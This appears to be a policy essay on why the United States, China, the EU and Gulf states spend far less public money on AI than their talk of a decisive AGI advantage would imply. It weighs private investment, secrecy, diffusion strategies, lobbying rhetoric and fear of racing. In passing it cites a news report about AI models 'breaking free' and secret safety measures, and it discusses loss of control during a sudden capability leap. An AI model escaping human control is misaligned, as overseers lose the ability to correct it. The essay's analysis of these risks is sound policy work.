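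Growth rates may be more useful than peaks for judging whether a crash programme has begun. Going by Stanford HAI's yearly totals, US public awards for AI doubled in 2021, to about $2.4 billion, and rose by 64% in 2022. Growth then slowed to about 20% a year in 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT had made AI famous. At 20% a year, awards would take about 17 years to reach $127 billion. The Pentagon's request would have provided nearly half of that increase in a single budget.

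## Does private investment make public spending unnecessary?

American companies already spend several times as much on AI as a programme the size of the Manhattan Project would cost today. A US government that expected AI to bring a decisive advantage might therefore decide that it had little to add. It could approve power plants, limit regulation and let Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pay for AI development. On this view, low public spending is consistent with what American leaders say about AI.

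A lack of money doesn't seem to be holding the companies back. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity. Public money might not have made the suppliers any faster. Competition may also help more than a bigger budget. If nobody knows which approach will lead to AGI, several companies trying different ones may reach it sooner than a single government project, especially a badly run one.

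The Trump administration often talks as if private investment makes public spending unnecessary. When it announced the AI companies' accord in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

### The top-up rule with current figures

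Under the top-up rule, a government adds only the difference between the total effort it wants from its side and what its companies already provide. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capex in 2026, but most of this is not effort towards a decisive prize. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading developers. If they get a third of it and use half of that for research, the share Gan assumed, then a sixth of the capex counts as effort towards the prize, or about $122 billion a year.

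The table shows how much the US government should add each year if the prize is worth $50 trillion, the contest lasts three years and the companies keep spending at this rate. In the middle column, China is an equal rival that spends the contest model's recommended amount. In the last column, China continues to spend about $65 billion a year, and a sixth of that counts too. The $65 billion is the sum of the $35 billion of announced public money, the $12.4 billion of private investment that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, and a third of the 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) that Alibaba promised in 2025 to spend over three years on cloud computing and AI.

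| Chance that the prize exists | US top-up against an equal rival ($ billion a year) | US top-up against China's present spending ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 87 | 0 |
| 10% | 295 | 2 |
| 20% | 712 | 58 |

Private investment justifies a small public budget only if officials think the United States is comfortably ahead of China. If China isn't racing, a government that sees a 10% chance of decisive advantage from AI needs to add only $2 billion a year, less than the United States already awards. If China is an equal rival, the same government should add $295 billion a year, which as a share of GDP is more than twice the Manhattan Project's peak.

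### What companies won't buy for the state

The rule also assumes that private spending achieves the same things as public spending. This assumption looks weakest for security. A company deciding how well to guard its models considers the business it would lose if someone stole them, but not what the country would lose.

On the table's assumptions, the United States would have a 92% chance of winning against China's present effort. If China could steal enough to get the benefit of half the American effort, that chance would fall to 63%. For a government that thinks a $50 trillion prize is 10% likely, the drop is an expected loss of about $1.4 trillion. No company would lose that much, so none would spend as much on preventing theft as the government's loss would justify.

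*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report that found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. As recently as 30 November 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher urged Washington in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* to treat the labs' security as its own responsibility instead of a private business decision.

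Safety raises a similar problem, because a company that causes a catastrophe bears only part of the damage. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House was developing secret safety measures with AI companies, though lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc".

A company's lead in AI also doesn't automatically belong to the state. Patell and Guest reply that the government could buy powerful AI from independent companies, since contractors already make most of its weapons. But a maker of fighter jets depends on the government for most of its sales and needs its permission to export, whereas AI developers earn money from ordinary customers around the world and answer to shareholders who may include foreign state funds. They can also refuse military work, as Anthropic did when it rejected the Pentagon's terms.

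Rivals may not distinguish private American investment in AI from a national programme. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power. Private investment could therefore provoke as much fear as a national programme would, without giving the United States the same control.

The next table lists what a government that expected AI to bring decisive advantage would still have to provide alongside private investment, and what the United States had publicly done by early December 2026.

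| Need | What the United States has done |
|---|---|
| Protection against foreign theft | Warned about distillation, but dropped the export control on model weights |
| Tests of what models can do | Requested $27 million for CAISI |
| Data centres for secret work | Requested $46 billion, most of which Congress seems unlikely to grant |
| Warning of Chinese progress | Ordered a Pentagon study and had CAISI test foreign models |
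| Electricity and sites | Sped up reviews and offered federal land |
| Access to the best models in an emergency | Relied on contracts, voluntary promises and threats |
| A backup if the companies fail | No public programme |

The government has done the most on electricity and sites, the help that companies profit from most directly. Private investment can't explain the gaps in the other rows, because companies have little reason to pay for those things. Cost doesn't explain the gaps well either, except for the data centres. CAISI's budget could grow a hundredfold and still be less than half the government's AI awards in 2024. Some of the missing work may be secret, especially on security and intelligence.

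### How often has the state controlled new technology?

A government might let companies do most of the work and take control near the end. A study posted on an internet forum roughly estimates how often the US government has controlled important innovations. It used 27.5 cases from a list by the researcher Bill Anderson-Samways. The cases date from 1886 to 2023 and include the computer and the first synthetic virus. The list covers technologies with uses across the economy, ambitious goals of serious scientific fields, and technologies with both civilian and military uses.

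The study counted the government as in control if it could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying the technology. By that standard, the government controlled 7.7 of the cases, or 28%. (The count is fractional because several parties shared some projects.) The rate was 35% during the world wars and the Cold War and 19% in peacetime. It was 38% for the eight projects that cost the equivalent of more than a billion dollars in today's economy.

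One reader objected to how the study coded control. The study gave the aeroplane a zero because the Wright brothers were private inventors, although aircraft makers worked for the government during the Second World War. It also gave a zero to the decoding of the human genome, which the government had initiated, directed and largely funded. The study's author replied that the labels were reasonable on average. The reader answered that, by the same logic, AI would count as private forever because the inventors of neural networks had little government involvement.

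This criticism seriously weakens the comparison between war and peace. Both disputed cases presumably belong to the peacetime group, which has only 12 cases. If the government had controlled both, the peacetime rate would be 36%, slightly above the wartime rate. The overall rate would rise only to 35%, so it is safer to conclude that the government has controlled a substantial minority of such technologies.

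*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applied a stricter test to 35 American innovations. An innovation passed only if the government decided when development started and stopped and also acquired the result. The share that passed ranged from 23% of past AI developments to 78% of megaprojects, which cost over 0.1% of GDP. AI development now fits both categories, so this history can support very different forecasts of the government's role.

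The institute showed these figures to six professional forecasters and five experts on US policy. It asked them to assume that an American developer builds AI that speeds up AI research tenfold by 2035, and to estimate the chance that a government-led project builds and acquires the first such system. Their average estimate was 34%, with an uncertainty range of 11% to 61%.

| Form of project | Chance |
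|---|---|
| A consortium of several labs | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| A government lab | 4% |
| A company nationalised partway through | 4% |
| A company legally compelled to do the work | 3% |

The forecast leaves out the possibility that a government waits until the system exists and then acquires it. Three participants thought this was more likely than a government-led project, so the chance that the government ends up with the system could be well above 34%.

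### Can a government afford to wait?

People who expect the state to take over AI can point to a long history. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments have taken authority over the national security uses of every technology that changed the balance of state power, whoever invented it. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* offers electricity as a counterexample, since every army needs it but it mostly stayed private, with the government as a customer. The comparison is fair if AI is a general-purpose technology, but nobody gained permanent dominance by having electricity first, so it is weak evidence of what a government would do if it expected AI to bring a decisive advantage. *Whether governments will control AGI is important* expects governments to want more control the more they believe in AGI's potential.

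The US government has several ways to take control late. It could sign a contract if the company agreed. It could also regulate, and Conner argues in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the Trump administration already runs a de facto licensing system for AI models. In October, the framework behind that system was still unpublished, and it was unclear which models it covered. The same month, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that didn't cooperate, which is a serious threat to companies with customers abroad (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*).

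Legal compulsion would also have precedents. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned this wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

Trump has also considered buying shares. When asked whether the United States might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). But in June, Stan had found that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public such stakes (2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*).

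Waiting has already made it much more expensive for a government to buy a stake in an AI company. Anthropic was worth $183 billion in September 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and about $1.75 trillion when its shares began trading 14 months later. The cost of a 10% stake rose from about $18 billion to $175 billion. A government that expected AI to become so powerful should have wanted to buy early, even if it cared only about returns.

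The public debate about ownership is mostly about things other than beating China, and none of the following sources presents ownership mainly as a way to do that. In a remark quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, Trump described the idea as making Americans "a partnership in this revolution", which sounds like sharing the profits. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction, but wants to take it away from "oligarchs" to protect people's jobs, freedom and lives. The R Street Institute (2026), in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that every major technological revolution prompts calls like this.

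Waiting can still be sensible for a government that is unsure whether AI could deliver permanent dominance. If it thinks the chance is 10%, then by its own estimate there is a 90% chance that waiting saves it from paying for a project that could not have succeeded. But it has to recognise when to act and then move quickly. Some of the institute's participants doubted that it would, because AI that speeds up research may attract less attention than something like a new weapon. If research were moving ten times as fast, six months of legal argument would set the government back by the equivalent of five years of progress at the old pace. Key employees might also resign, and government labs are too far behind to finish the work without them.

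A government that planned to take control late would therefore prepare now. It would put inspectors inside the companies, give security clearances to key staff, settle its legal powers and build secure data centres. The United States has begun some of this, with its licensing framework and Michael's planned system for reporting incidents. If it did the rest, a small budget could be part of a serious plan.

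### Why the argument travels badly

China has much less private money to rely on than the United States, which had 23 times as much private AI investment in 2025 by Stanford HAI's count. Under the same assumptions as before, a Chinese government that thought the prize was 10% likely would want to add about $320 billion a year, or 1.6% of its GDP, in response to the American companies' effort. If it thought the prize was 1% likely, it would want to add only about $16 billion a year of useful effort. It has announced about $35 billion, much of it for ordinary chips or in the form of loans. China's budget therefore fits doubt about the prize much better than confidence in it, unless a shortage of chips makes extra money useless.

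Waiting to take control of a private AI company may suit China better than the United States. The Chinese government already influences which investors its AI companies take money from and where their researchers travel, so it could probably take control of one faster than the US government could, and for far less than the market price.

Europe had $20.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025, about 7% of the American total. The EU hopes that companies will pay for most of its gigafactories, which is different from adding public money to what companies already spend. If the EU wanted an independent chance at decisive advantage, its governments would have to fund most of the effort themselves.

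Private investment is hard to define in the Gulf because the main investors there are the states themselves. Stanford HAI counts $2 billion of private investment in Saudi Arabia in 2025 and $4.2 billion in the UAE since 2013. The UAE total is less than half of what MGX planned to invest in a single year. Much of the Gulf states' money goes to American developers, so foreign governments provide some of the private investment that might make more US government spending unnecessary.

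## Do small budgets show disbelief, political constraint, secrecy or a different aim?

Private investment can explain some of the gap between American leaders' words and their AI budgets, but little of the gap in China or Europe. Leaders may doubt that AI will give any country a decisive advantage. They may believe it will but fail to get the money, or they may spend the money in secret. They may expect to gain more from spreading AI through their economies than from building the best system first. Some may talk about a race because they want contracts or lighter regulation. Others may believe in a decisive advantage but fear the consequences of racing for it.

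More than one of these explanations can apply to the same government. Inexpensive decisions help most in telling them apart, because a government that expects AI to bring decisive advantage but lacks money can still guard model weights, and one that fears losing control of AI can still pay for safety tests.

### Do leaders doubt that the prize exists?

Rendall and colleagues think policymakers will tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. American leaders have at least heard the idea. In 2023 President Biden described an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning", as Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted. Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, had run a planning exercise the year before on an AI race with China, which covered the possible arrival of AGI, according to an article reposted in Briefly's *Did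 America just lose the AI race to China?*

Sullivan's statements are some of the best direct evidence of what a senior official believed. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes his policy of staying several generations ahead of China in chips and AI. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), he said that applying AI would define the future. That view is closer to a diffusion strategy than to a race for superintelligence. With three days left in office, he warned in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that the next few years would decide whether China or America prevailed.

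Sullivan later told PBS about eight scenarios for the competition, which depend on whether superintelligence is near, whether a country that fell behind could catch up, and whether China is racing. In the most dangerous scenario, superintelligence is near, catching up is hard and China is racing, so the first country to reach superintelligence gains "an enduring advantage". Even odds on each question would give that scenario a 12.5% chance. In the contest model, a 1% chance of a $50 trillion prize justifies spending $125 billion. So either Sullivan's colleagues thought the scenario very unlikely, or they thought an enduring advantage was worth much less than permanent dominance, or something else kept them from spending more.

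Officials may have spent little because they expected the advantage to come later. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a March 2025 interview, Biden's AI adviser Ben Buchanan said his team had been building a foundation for something that would not arrive during their time in office. But a delay alone shouldn't shrink a budget very much. At a discount rate of 5% a year, an advantage 20 years away is worth 38% as much as the same advantage today. Leaders who care mainly about their own term would discount it far more steeply. A reader commenting on the interview was less charitable, concluding that officials who understood what the AI companies say they are building would nationalise or ban it.

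Some of President Trump's advisers openly rejected the premise that AI will bring decisive advantage. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. Both views fit the decisions to sell H200 chips to China and to drop the export control on model weights. A shortage of money can't explain those decisions, because deciding otherwise would have cost little.

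Krishnan made that remark before the biggest AI advances of 2026. Rendall and colleagues, writing in the autumn, thought the use of AI to write AI code might already be the early stage of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. By then Trump was talking about superintelligence. He announced the Super Intelligence Force the week after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026), but had not said what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The advances seem to have changed the administration's language and some of its rules, but so far they have hardly changed its budget.

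Chinese officials say less about their beliefs. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, but Transformer finds no concerted move to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a state-led AGI project would need. The five-year plan released in March 2026 promises to "explore development paths" for AGI, which shows interest but little urgency. US intelligence agencies judged in their public threat assessment for 2025 that China wanted to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. That kind of influence is market leadership, which Chinese leaders could want without believing that AI will bring decisive advantage.

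Surveys of AI researchers don't tell us what officials believe, but they show what a well-informed official might have heard. The 2,778 experts in a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. An official who accepted that date could comfortably leave the spending to a successor. Many experts now expect AGI within a decade, which makes waiting harder to defend.

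There are also good reasons to doubt that any lead would last. The sceptic quoted by the Lowy Institute expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, just as the Soviet Union followed the United States in getting the atomic bomb. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, says that open models regularly catch up with the leaders within months, which gives second-tier states access to modern AI. European or Gulf leaders who expect this to continue have little reason to pay to be first.

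### Belief without the votes or the money

Some officials may believe that AI will bring decisive advantage but be unable to get the money for it. Lackey describes how this can happen. When the White House issued its June directives on adopting AI, the Pentagon had already put the cost of the war with Iran at $29 billion, and a later estimate was $34 billion to $42 billion. The navy was cutting exercises, flying hours and recruit training. Lackey says the commands that most needed AI software were often the least able to pay for it.

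Budget cycles delay changes in spending. The Pentagon published its fiscal 2027 request in April 2026, so officials had written it before most of that year's advances. An official who changed their mind that summer could first show it in the fiscal 2028 request, for money that starts in October 2027. The federal deficit, about $1.8 trillion in fiscal 2025, makes any new programme harder to pass, although $46 billion for the AI arsenal would have added less than 3% to it. Divided government can explain some of the caution of Biden's last two years, when Republicans held the House, but not caution in 2025 and 2026, when Republicans controlled both chambers.

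If politics were the main obstacle, we would expect large requests, small appropriations and heavy use of measures that don't need a vote. The stalled AI arsenal fits the first two. But the White House also asked for less AI money at the National Science Foundation and only $27 million for the centre that tests rivals' models, though Congress didn't force it to do either.

China is a useful comparison because the Politburo doesn't need an opposition party's votes. China has announced public AI spending of about 0.17% of GDP a year, almost the same share as the Pentagon's full request. If Chinese leaders were convinced that AI would bring decisive advantage, and only the need for votes held back American spending, China should be spending far more. Indebted local governments and a shortage of chips may limit Chinese spending, but they don't explain why Beijing restricts purchases of American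 chips. Gulf rulers face even fewer political limits, though they couldn't outspend the superpowers anyway. The EU's weak fiscal powers explain the form of its programme better than its size.

### What could a government hide?

Most of Congress approved the Manhattan Project's money without knowing what it was for, but no government could hide an AI programme of that scale for long without a visible jump in its spending totals. At the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, the programme would cost the United States $127 billion a year. The country keeps the details of its intelligence spending secret but publishes the total, which was about $106 billion in fiscal 2024. The Pentagon has other classified programmes, but spending that much through them would also visibly raise the government's totals.

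A smaller project is more plausible. If the United States secretly spent $10 billion on a data centre, at Stargate UAE's cost per megawatt it would get about 330 megawatts of capacity and over 100,000 advanced chips. The data centre would use as much electricity as roughly 280,000 American homes, so the local power company would notice. The chip maker would also notice, as would anyone looking at satellite images. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that American intelligence could track Chinese AI in a similar way, by watching data centres' use of the power grid, chip smuggling, and key organisations and researchers.

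A government could hide the work done in a known data centre more easily than it could hide the data centre itself. It could pay a cloud company to run secret work in existing buildings. Spending $10 billion a year this way would equal about 1.4% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest in 2026. Outsiders could count the chips correctly and still not know who was using them.

People are harder to hide than computers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission and inferred that they were working on a bomb. A similar silence would be weaker evidence today because AI companies already keep much of their research private. But if hundreds of well-known researchers left their jobs at once, their colleagues and competitors would know within days.

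Hiding a project from voters is easier than hiding it from a rival. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI labs. If so, secrecy would keep the programme out of public budgets but would not protect the lead it was meant to create. Katzke and Futerman think the scale of a superintelligence project would probably make secrecy impossible.

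Secrecy therefore can't explain why there are no $100 billion budgets, but it could explain why some cheap work appears to be missing, such as spying on rivals' laboratories or planning how to take over a company in an emergency. The Pentagon plans some secret AI spending, having requested $2.4 billion for classified "AI-enabled deterrence".

China could hide more because it has no free press or independent legislature. But it is short of advanced chips, so a large secret project would have to take them from companies that badly want them. Such a project would also have given China a strong reason to import the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. The EU and the Gulf states have less room for secrecy. The EU publishes its budget in detail, although its members' armies might hide small projects. American suppliers and licensing officials know where most of the Gulf's advanced chips are.

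Assuming that a rival has a large secret project is also dangerous, because it can lead a government to rush its own. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their haste on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress.

### Spreading AI instead of racing

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers rise by using general-purpose technologies widely, more than by inventing them first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he compares Germany and the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany led in chemicals, but the United States got further ahead economically because it spread machine tools and standardised production across many industries, helped by schools that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. Ding and Allan Dafoe make a similar argument about electricity, which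 they say changed armies slowly and largely by making whole economies more productive.

Katzke and Futerman cite that work and partly accept it. They think that if AI develops gradually, rivals will keep rough military parity by developing and spreading it themselves. So a leader's choice between racing and diffusion should depend on whether the leader expects a sudden leap in capability.

A government following Ding's advice would spend on training, adoption and cheap access for ordinary companies, and would care little who built the best model. China's AI+ plan fits this well. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that China is building the base for using AI at scale. China installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer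 that diffusion suits China's strong industry, plentiful data from particular sectors and mid-level talent. But China also has too few chips for a race based on computing power, so it may be focusing on diffusion out of necessity. Ding has argued that China is better at inventing technologies than at spreading them.

The EU fits too, since it reserves much of its public computing time for small companies and public offices. The United States fits less well. Sacks defined winning in terms of the spread of American technology, and the June directives were about adoption. But training engineers matters a great deal in Ding's theory, and the White House proposed cutting the agency that funds the most university research in computing. The US strategy seems to focus more on selling technology abroad than on spreading skills at home.

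### Talking about a race to get something else

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors argue that technology companies and their allies have used the idea of a race with China to get contracts and weaken regulation. One of those co-authors gives many examples in an article for Transformer. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that restrictions could put America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, opponents of a California bill on AI safety tests said it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the company has also used the race to argue against copyright rules.

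Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

If people invoke the AI race to promote policies they already want, we would expect them to invoke it for conflicting policies, and they do. Anthropic cites competition with China to support chip controls, while Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology. Lawfare reports that in 2025, supporters of a ban on state AI laws ran advertisements saying "we can't let China get the upper hand". If the goal is lighter regulation, a small public budget is no surprise, because lighter regulation costs the Treasury nothing.

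Lobbying for contracts has had some success. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's AI request grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while companies such as Palantir and Scale AI warned about China and won large contracts. But the increase is tiny compared with what a real race would cost, and the military's interest in useful software could explain it just as well.

Companies that sincerely expected superintelligence would also lobby for contracts and lighter rules, so a commercial motive doesn't make their claims false. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are true believers, and the Biden administration's chip controls cost a powerful American company billions. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, but he argues that China isn't racing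 for that advantage.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) treats AGI mainly as a story that attracts investment. It argues that companies keep the money coming by making promises too large and distant for anyone to test. Rapid progress since it was published makes this argument less convincing about AGI. It is a better criticism of claims about permanent dominance, which no present AI system could confirm or refute.

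Talk of AI dominance can start a real race even if it is insincere. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said its opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. British experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* also warn that the idea of an arms race could become self-fulfilling.

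This explanation fits the United States best. It hardly applies to China, whose leaders don't promise lasting dominance. European and Gulf leaders announce investment totals far above what they will spend, but mostly to attract investors or please allies.

### Holding back out of fear

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. They start by granting that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any military.

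If superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage, a rival that saw the state's project nearing completion would have reason to attack it, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. The state could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do, didn't know about the project or thought they could win the race themselves. But people who argue for racing assume that states understand what superintelligence could do. Rivals would think they could win only if the race were close, and then the state couldn't be sure of winning.

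The state would also have to control what it built. The sudden leap in capability that makes the advantage decisive also gives people the least time to notice and correct mistakes. If the state did keep control, the few people in charge would gain the same overwhelming power over their own citizens. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive this.

They conclude that the superpowers face a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint but neither wants to be the only one holding back. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race by both sides at 2 and holding back alone at 1. It should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. If racing alone is worth 3.5, that threshold rises to about 67%. If racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, as in a prisoner's dilemma, the state should race however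 much it trusts its rival.

Inspections could create some of that trust. Katzke and Futerman think inspections would work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. This may be the weakest step in their argument, since companies now develop the most advanced systems as commercial products, in data centres that also serve ordinary customers. People who expect AI to bring decisive advantage could also disagree with *The Manhattan Trap* about the risks. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could make relations between the powers more stable.

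*Counter considerations on AI arms races* separates the claim that AI could bring a decisive advantage from the claim that racing for it is America's best option. A government could accept the first claim and reject the second. Its AI budget would then be small, but it would also push for agreements with rivals, pay for safety research and slow its own companies down.

The United States has done little of this. Its AI Action Plan promises to remove regulation, and its companies are building as fast as they can. There are a few signs of restraint. Sullivan favoured "managed competition" with China, in which the two compete hard but keep enough guardrails to avoid conflict, as 80,000 Hours' *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach* explains. In 2026 the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. But Bessent wrote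 that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard.

China's calls for cooperation fit this explanation better, but they also suit a country that is behind and wants the leader to slow down. The EU regulates AI more strictly than the others, but mainly to protect people from ordinary harms. The Gulf states show little sign of holding back.

### Which explanations fit which governments?

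The table gives the behaviour that would best distinguish each explanation, and how well it fits each government's record.

| Explanation | What we should see | United States | China | European Union | Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders doubt the prize or think it distant | Neglect of even cheap precautions | Well since 2025, partly before | Well | Well | Can't tell, since they might not compete anyway |
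| Politics or money blocks believers | Large requests, small grants, full use of free tools | Partly | Poorly | Partly | Poorly |
| The money is secret | Unexplained use of power, chips and researchers | Only for small projects | Only for small or medium projects | Poorly | Poorly |
| The aim is diffusion | Spending on users and skills | Partly | Well | Well | Partly |
| The talk serves other ends | One slogan for conflicting policies | Well | Poorly | Partly | Partly |
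| Leaders fear a race | Agreements, safety spending and slower companies | Poorly | Partly | Poorly | Poorly |

Current data can't show whether China and the EU have small budgets because they doubt AI will bring decisive advantage or because they aim to spread its use. A leader who thinks AI resembles electricity will do both. In China, disbelief is also hard to distinguish from fear of a race, because either would lead the government to spend modestly on AGI and call for cooperation.

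In the United States, disbelief and self-interested talk are the hardest two explanations to tell apart. An official who doubts that AI will bring decisive advantage, but says it will in order to get rid of regulations, will produce the same budget as one who repeats the claim without thinking about what it implies. Disbelief and political constraint are easier to tell apart, except in the case of the AI arsenal, where either could explain why the White House relied on a special budget bill.
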